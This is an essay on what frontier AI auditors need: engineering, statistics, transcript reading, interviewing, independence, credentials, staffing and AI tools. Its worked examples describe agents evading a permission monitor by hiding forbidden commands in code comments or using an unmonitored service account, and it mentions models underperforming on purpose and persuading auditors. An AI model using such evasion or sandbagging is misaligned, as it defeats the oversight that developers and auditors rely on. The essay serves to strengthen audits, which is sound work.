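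This weakens the claim that specialists know which steps are difficult. They knew enough to build a serious test, but the results showed that they were wrong about where some of the difficulty lay. Specialists are most useful for proposing likely bottlenecks, which the auditor can then test on real people where that is safe. Overestimating the danger could also do harm by leading a developer to block useful medical research.

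A more practical objection is that specialists are scarce. Suppose an audit produces 2,000 answers about laboratory work, and a specialist needs 15 minutes to grade each one. Grading them all would take 500 hours. The specialist could instead grade a random sample of 200 in 50 hours, and the auditor could use those grades to check a judge model that graded all 2,000. But a sample of 200 could easily miss a rare answer that revealed something very dangerous.

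Auditors still need specialists, although the newest objection is that models now outscore them. In 2025, o3 got almost twice as many virology questions right as the specialists did, but this could be measured only because virologists had written the questions and checked one another's answers. A group of experts working carefully on a few questions can be more reliable than one expert working alone through many. A model used as a grader may also share the mistakes of the model it is grading.

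Specialists should still be ready to learn from a model that knows more than they do, but they need to consult it carefully. In the persuasion experiments, participants were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of its claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI systems with goals of their own could use persuasion on their auditors. Specialists might be better than the public at spotting false claims, but they could protect themselves further by recording their own judgement before reading the model's explanation.

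As models improve, they may eventually give answers that no expert can mark. Physical experiments would help with some of these. In the laboratory trial, a machine counted the living cells and a sequencing service read the DNA, so the result did not depend on anyone's opinion of the advice. Auditors cannot run a similar experiment for the design of a nuclear weapon, so they will still need people with the right clearance to read the answers.

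## The skills and qualifications of an AI auditor

Auditing a frontier developer involves many different tasks, and a mistake in any of them can invalidate the conclusion. For example, a physicist with the right security clearance can tell whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, but may not notice that the test software cut the answer short.

### The skill behind each task

Suppose a developer lets AI agents write much of its code and claims that its monitoring system detects any agent that exceeds its permissions. An outside auditor has three months to check the claim.

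The auditor has to build situations in which an agent could exceed its permissions, and run them hundreds of times. This takes software engineering, and an auditor who is bad at it may mistake a fault in the test for a weakness in the model. For example, if the test software shows the agent only the first 2,000 characters of each file, the agent may never see the password it needs, and the auditor would then report that the agent could not get past the monitor. In its 2026 job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR asks for engineers who can debug unfamiliar systems from their logs and spot bugs in transcripts.

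The auditor also needs experimental design and statistics. Suppose the auditor tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks and reports only the best result. If the agent has a 50% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the prompt, the best of the 20 results will still average about 63% by luck alone. An auditor who doesn't know this will overstate the agent's ability. Running the best prompt on new tasks would reveal the mistake.

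Reading transcripts takes patience, because the explanation for an odd action may be hundreds of lines away. An auditor who reads only the passages a search tool has flagged might see an agent write that it will turn off a check, and call this sabotage. But the user may have asked for this 400 lines earlier. According to its *Research Scientist/Engineer* job posting, Apollo Research looks for people who can find patterns in thousands of transcripts and who know when counting is the wrong method.

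An unskilled auditor asks leading questions when interviewing staff. An engineer who is asked "You review every alert within a day, don't you?" will probably agree. If the auditor instead asks what happened to last Tuesday's alerts, the engineer may remember that 300 of them still have not been reviewed.

The developer will also supply documents, and the auditor has to work out where the information in each one came from. Three reports may all state that the monitor covers 99% of agent sessions. If the figure in all three came from one spreadsheet, the reports repeat a single unverified claim and don't confirm one another.

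Auditors who can't keep information confidential may do more harm than the flaws they find. If an auditor carelessly pasted an unreleased model's transcripts into a public chatbot to get a summary, other developers might refuse to give the auditor's organisation access. Attackers also target auditors, and METR (2026) worked with security consultants to investigate the attacks it suffered that year.

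After the tests, the auditor has to write a conclusion no stronger than the evidence. If a monitor caught all 40 staged attempts by agents to exceed their permissions, the auditor can write that it detected 40 attempts of the kinds the auditor thought of. It would be overconfident to write that the monitor detects agents that exceed their permissions.

Finally, the auditor has to resist pressure, which may be friendly. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reports. An auditor who has shared an office with the monitoring team for three months may soften a fair criticism to avoid embarrassing people who have been helpful. The opposite mistake is to treat every objection as pressure and ignore a valid correction.

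Temperament plays some part in this. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after three years at OpenAI, told TIME in 2024 (*Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) that she had been among the company's more openly critical employees and felt she would be more effective outside it. But courage can't make up for a bad arrangement, because an investigator can't report on records that the company leaves out. flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role* objects that in the Hugging Face investigation OpenAI set the period under review, assembled the data and hosted the investigators.

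### What employers ask for

Job advertisements are a useful check on this list because they show which skills employers will pay for. The table draws on 15 advertisements: four from METR, one from Apollo Research, two from Transluce, two from AISI (one listed by Effective Altruism) and six from CAISI, including NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security*. The copies that have dates are from February to August 2026.

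| Requirement | Non-profit evaluators | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | METR lists none; Apollo Research welcomes self-taught candidates | CAISI accepts a PhD or three years of graduate study in place of experience for a standards post |
| Research record | METR wants people who have carried out machine-learning projects, for its general technical post | AI Security Institute accepts papers, blog posts or other public work; CAISI wants a year of specialised research for a biology post |
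| Coding | METR and Apollo Research want strong software engineers | CAISI wants advanced machine learning or software engineering for a senior assessment post |
| Communication | METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all want people who can explain findings to outsiders | CAISI wants a cyber specialist who can document and brief technical findings |
| Clearance or nationality | METR and Apollo Research list no clearance and can sponsor visas | CAISI requires a top secret clearance for the cyber post; one AISI post is for UK nationals with Security Clearance |

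The non-profits care more about what candidates can do than about their formal education. Built In's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* listing, apparently for AISI, calls for at least one substantial research project involving engineering and experiment design. Experience still matters a great deal for some posts. METR (2026) wants at least eight years of cloud experience from the engineer who manages its test infrastructure, which can run many thousands of isolated environments at once.

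These employers also prefer to test candidates on practical tasks. Apollo Research sets a take-home test of about two and a half hours, followed by three technical interviews based closely on the job, and advises candidates to prepare by building their own evaluation. METR's *Careers* describes a process that can include a coding test, paid work tests and an in-office trial of about two days. Unlike a degree, a test like this could show whether a candidate notices the truncated files in the monitoring example.

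The advertisements support most of the list, especially engineering, transcript reading and clear writing. But none of the METR or Apollo Research advertisements lists interviewing as a required skill, or any knowledge of auditing standards. The closest is METR's advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, which lists experience of formal investigations, such as those into transport or chemical accidents, as a bonus. This may be because these organisations still spend much of their time testing models. As they take on more work inside companies, they will probably need people who know how to question an engineer and trace a figure to its source.

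Security clearance requirements can exclude good candidates. AISI hires people of almost any nationality for technical posts, and some of its posts need no vetting. But Developed Vetting, the highest level it lists, usually requires at least ten years of living in the UK, so a foreign researcher who recently moved there might be unable to work on the most sensitive material.

### Three routes into the work

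AI auditors come from machine learning, from security or science, and from financial or compliance auditing. In the monitoring example, an auditor from each background would find a different flaw.

A **machine-learning researcher** might read the monitor's instructions and guess that it does not check comments inside code closely enough. Tests could then show that agents get past it by putting forbidden commands there. Researchers know how training shapes a model, how to draw out its abilities and how to design an experiment. They often lack experience of organisations, so they may test the monitor thoroughly but never ask whether anybody reads its alerts.

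A **security tester** would be more likely to look for ways around the monitor, and might find an old service account whose sessions never reach it. For its cyberforensics post, METR wants people who have investigated severe incidents from start to finish and can trace an intruder through cloud systems and reconstruct a timeline from the logs. They must also know enough about how developers train and deploy models to reason about root causes. Someone who knows only conventional intruders might assume the agent had a plan, when training had simply rewarded it for finishing tasks by any available means.

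Domain scientists take a similar route. Transluce's *AI Behavior Researcher, Child Safety and Mental Health* does not require specialists to be pure machine-learning engineers, but they should be comfortable adapting simulated users and improving the rubrics and prompts that judge models follow. A psychologist could correct a test that rewards the wrong kind of sympathy, while relying on engineers to build the software. The main risk is that the scientist judges the answers expertly but misses a fault in how the test produced them.

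A **financial or compliance auditor** would start by asking for a complete list of agent sessions and comparing it with an independent record, such as the bills for computing power. If the bills cover 10,000 sessions and the monitor has records of 9,600, 4% are missing, which the other two auditors might not have noticed. This auditor is also used to documenting each step so that a colleague can repeat it. But without technical training, they could confirm that the monitor received every session and not know whether it could detect a clever attack.

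James and Chase Malackowski, writing in The Korea Times, make a similar comparison between organisations. In their view, the large accounting firms know how to audit a company against a written set of controls. These firms will hire technical staff but struggle to fit that expertise into their existing methods. Specialist laboratories have the technical depth, but they test models and don't usually certify compliance. The Malackowskis' own company may hope to fill this gap, but the job advertisements support their account of the laboratories.

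None of the three routes is clearly the best. An engineer can learn to trace documents within a few months if a good auditor supervises the work. Learning to judge whether a test has brought out a model's full ability probably takes longer, because the methods keep changing and most of them are not written down. An organisation starting from nothing therefore has a reason to hire technical people first and train them in audit, provided an experienced auditor is available to teach them.

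### Why the team is the better unit

Auditing an AI company can require far more knowledge than one person can learn, since a single company's claims may involve virology, network security, statistics and corporate governance. For most technical skills, only one member of the audit team needs to have them, as long as the others know when to ask.

An audit team needs only one good statistician, but every member has to be discreet, because any one of them could leak a secret. If each of ten people has an independent 2% chance of leaking something during an audit, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. Every member also has to be willing to report unwelcome findings, because colleagues may never hear about evidence that someone decided to leave out.

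A team can also fail even when each member does their own part well. Suppose a biologist writes the questions, an engineer runs them and a statistician analyses the scores. The software records refusals as wrong answers, so the model appears to know very little biology. The biologist never saw the software, the engineer assumed that refusals should count as failures, and the statistician saw only a column of zeros and ones. Each member needs to know enough about the others' work to question it, and one person should be responsible for checking that the parts fit together.

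Few organisations employ all the specialists an audit needs, so Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming consortia. When a lead auditor subcontracts, it hires specialists for particular questions, and readers can hold it responsible for the whole report. However, it may not know enough to challenge the specialists' findings. In a consortium, several organisations share the audit, and each can take responsibility for the part it understands.

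A consortium can miss risks that arise from the combination of its members' findings. One member might find that the model's safeguards stop nearly all requests for help with weapons, while another finds that a skilled thief could copy the weights. Both findings could be correct and sound manageable separately, but the thief could then remove the safeguards, and neither member is responsible for reporting that. A consortium therefore needs somebody with the authority to write the joint conclusion and ask for more tests. It should also agree early on how to publish a disagreement.

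The size of the team matters as well as its mix. In Global Security Mag, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs comments on METR's six people at Anthropic. He recalls audits of large computer networks in which two auditors found real problems, but only in the areas they had time to reach. He wants the number of embedded staff to grow as models become more capable. A larger team would cover more but also increase the risk of leaks.

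### What the formal rules test

The EU's Code of Practice is the only one of the main rules that describes the competence of a model evaluation team in any detail. Under the code, teams should combine technical knowledge of AI with knowledge of the risk they are assessing. Any of these counts as a sign of such expertise: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience; having designed a published or widely used evaluation method for that risk; or three years of relevant work. These criteria are sensible and leave room for people without degrees. But someone could meet them through excellent work on one type of model and still be poor at testing the next, and the code doesn't require the team to be tested on a real problem.

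Illinois requires much less. According to the Malackowskis, SB 315 requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. If this paraphrase is accurate, a firm might qualify by having worked with such people, even if its own staff couldn't run a test. The law sets up no licence, registry or disciplinary board.

The Malackowskis add that many specialist laboratories have research relationships with developers, and they describe such relationships as the one arrangement the law forbids. But they also say the ban covers shared financial interests, which an unpaid research relationship might not create. This could matter, because a broad reading of the ban would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models.

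Mondaq reports that an organisation seeking state designation under California's SB 813 must show expertise in assessing AI risks and in identifying the metrics and methods behind its assessments. This could be a real test of ability, but its difficulty will depend on criteria that the Government Operations Agency has yet to publish. The agency could accept a list of qualifications, or it could give applicants a model and see what they find. The expert panel that reported to the governor in November went further and proposed a licence that the state could revoke if an auditor's technical expertise fell short. The state could then act when an auditor's skills went out of date, which a one-off test at entry would not allow.

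Registration under AB 1405 requires almost no proof of competence. An auditor must provide contact details, a description of its services, any certifications it holds and a written procedure that refers to recognised standards. An auditor that has never tested a frontier model could meet these requirements, yet it will have to display its registration number in its advertising, and customers may well take the number for a mark of quality. Registered auditors must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which could help a later reviewer identify careless auditors.

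The professional credentials were designed for other purposes. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI. The competence it requires of their auditors is the ability to assess a management system. An auditor who met this requirement could be well placed to check whether staff follow the developer's procedures, but might not know how to elicit a model's hacking ability.

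ISACA, a professional association for information systems auditors, introduced its Advanced in AI Audit credential in 2025. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification, and the exam covers AI governance and risk, AI operations, and audit tools and techniques. The credential is useful evidence that an experienced auditor has learned the vocabulary and common risks of AI. But ISACA did not design it specifically for frontier models, and an exam can't show whether the holder would notice a model underperforming on purpose.

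Brundage and colleagues propose a certification programme for frontier AI auditors, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. An endorsement in biology or security would be more informative than a general certificate, because developers and regulators could see what the holder is qualified to judge. The programme could include auditing games that mix harmless models with flawed ones. The organisers would need new models for every round, but the games would match the work much more closely than anything the current credentials require.

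### How many people can do it

Nobody publishes a reliable count of frontier AI auditors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work, and surveyed 152 people. Those figures describe an earlier, broader field that included audits of discrimination in ordinary software, so they don't show how many people could assess a frontier model today. The paper also recommended evaluating auditors formally and possibly accrediting them.

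The specialist organisations have few staff. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME, and about 30 when it published *Senior Software Engineer* in 2025. In November 2026 its website named 25 technical and seven operations staff, not counting leadership and policy staff. If the six METR people at Anthropic are all technical staff, about a quarter of METR's technical staff work with one company. Apollo Research's evaluations team had eight named members in June, and in November Apollo promised OpenAI a team of six for four months, though some of the six may be recent hires or come from other teams.

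METR seems to find hiring harder than raising money, because it competes for staff with the companies it assesses. It says that its base salaries are competitive with those at the top AI laboratories. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million, which would pay for roughly 180 years of one person's work at about $395,000 a year, the middle of the range it advertised for people who run evaluations. Benefits, computing and other costs would reduce this considerably, but the sum is still large for an organisation of METR's size.

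| Employer and post | Advertised annual pay |
|---|---|
| METR, cyberforensics | $402,000 to $579,000 |
| METR, running evaluations | $286,000 to $503,000 |
| Transluce, AI behaviour engineer | $310,000 to $500,000 |
| Apollo Research, evaluations in London | £100,000 to £200,000 |
| AISI, reserved post in London | £65,000 to £145,000, plus pension |

The figures for Transluce come from its *AI Behavior Engineer*, and those for AISI come from Effective Altruism's listing. Government employers have a harder time recruiting. According to one of its notices, CAISI hires under a special authority for occupations in which NIST has a severe shortage of candidates. It also seeks help from guest researchers and non-profit partners, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*.

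Whether the present workforce is big enough depends on what the audits involve. If five companies each needed a team of six for four months a year, the audits would take ten person-years annually, which existing organisations could probably manage if they dropped some of their research. If each company needed 40 people all year, the total would be 200, far more than METR and Apollo Research have combined. METR writes that its evaluations do not yet have the scale, reliability and speed that a formal role in regulation would require.

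Consulting firms could supply large numbers of people quickly, and Accenture's agreement with Anthropic suggests that at least one intends to. But a firm can't train hundreds of frontier specialists in a year if only a few dozen people know enough to teach them. If demand grows faster than the supply of specialists, audits are likely to become shallower, because checking documents is the easiest work to staff.

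### Which tasks AI now does

Auditors already use AI to get more done with this limited workforce. Apollo Research told applicants for 2026 that a new campaign starts every couple of weeks. It uses automation to build, run and analyse its evaluations, which helps it keep up this pace. METR's recent investigations have involved tens of thousands of agent actions, too many to read by hand, so it wants its forensic staff to build tools that sort transcripts, group similar behaviour and flag deception. METR has also explored automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as a way to measure how much AI speeds up research, according to its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026).

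AI agents have so far been good at searching and much weaker at judgement. In the auditing games, many agents working in parallel found a planted flaw about three times as often as a single agent, but Petri's summaries missed two of the three saboteurs. The agent that first searched Anthropic's transcripts for break-ins missed one of the four incidents, and METR's staff found no use for model-designed evaluations.

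These tests used different models and tasks, and the newest models may do better. For now, though, the results suggest that AI should do the first search and people should decide where to search, check for what it missed and interpret the findings.

That division changes which skills matter most. Suppose an audit takes 100 hours, of which people spend 60 reading transcripts and 40 designing tests, interviewing staff and writing. If AI cuts the reading to ten hours, the audit takes 50 hours, and the other work rises from 40% to 80% of the total. It then becomes easier to notice when a team is slow or careless at that work.

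Interviewing should become more valuable, since an engineer may tell a trusted person about a problem that isn't in any log. The ability to measure a tool's errors should also become more valuable, because an auditor without it has to take the tool's findings on trust. Apollo Research already asks candidates to know which models suit which tasks and when not to use AI. Engineering skills will remain important even if models write most of the code, because somebody has to notice when a generated test measures the wrong thing.

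Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate their procedures wherever feasible, partly so that others can repeat them. This is good advice, but it could make it harder to train new auditors. Many people learn what an ordinary transcript looks like by reading hundreds of dull ones, and this is the first job that organisations will hand to an AI tool. Someone who has read only the flagged transcripts may not know what the tool should have flagged. Organisations could have each recruit read a random batch by hand every month and compare the results with the tool's, which would also keep the estimate of the tool's error rate up to date.
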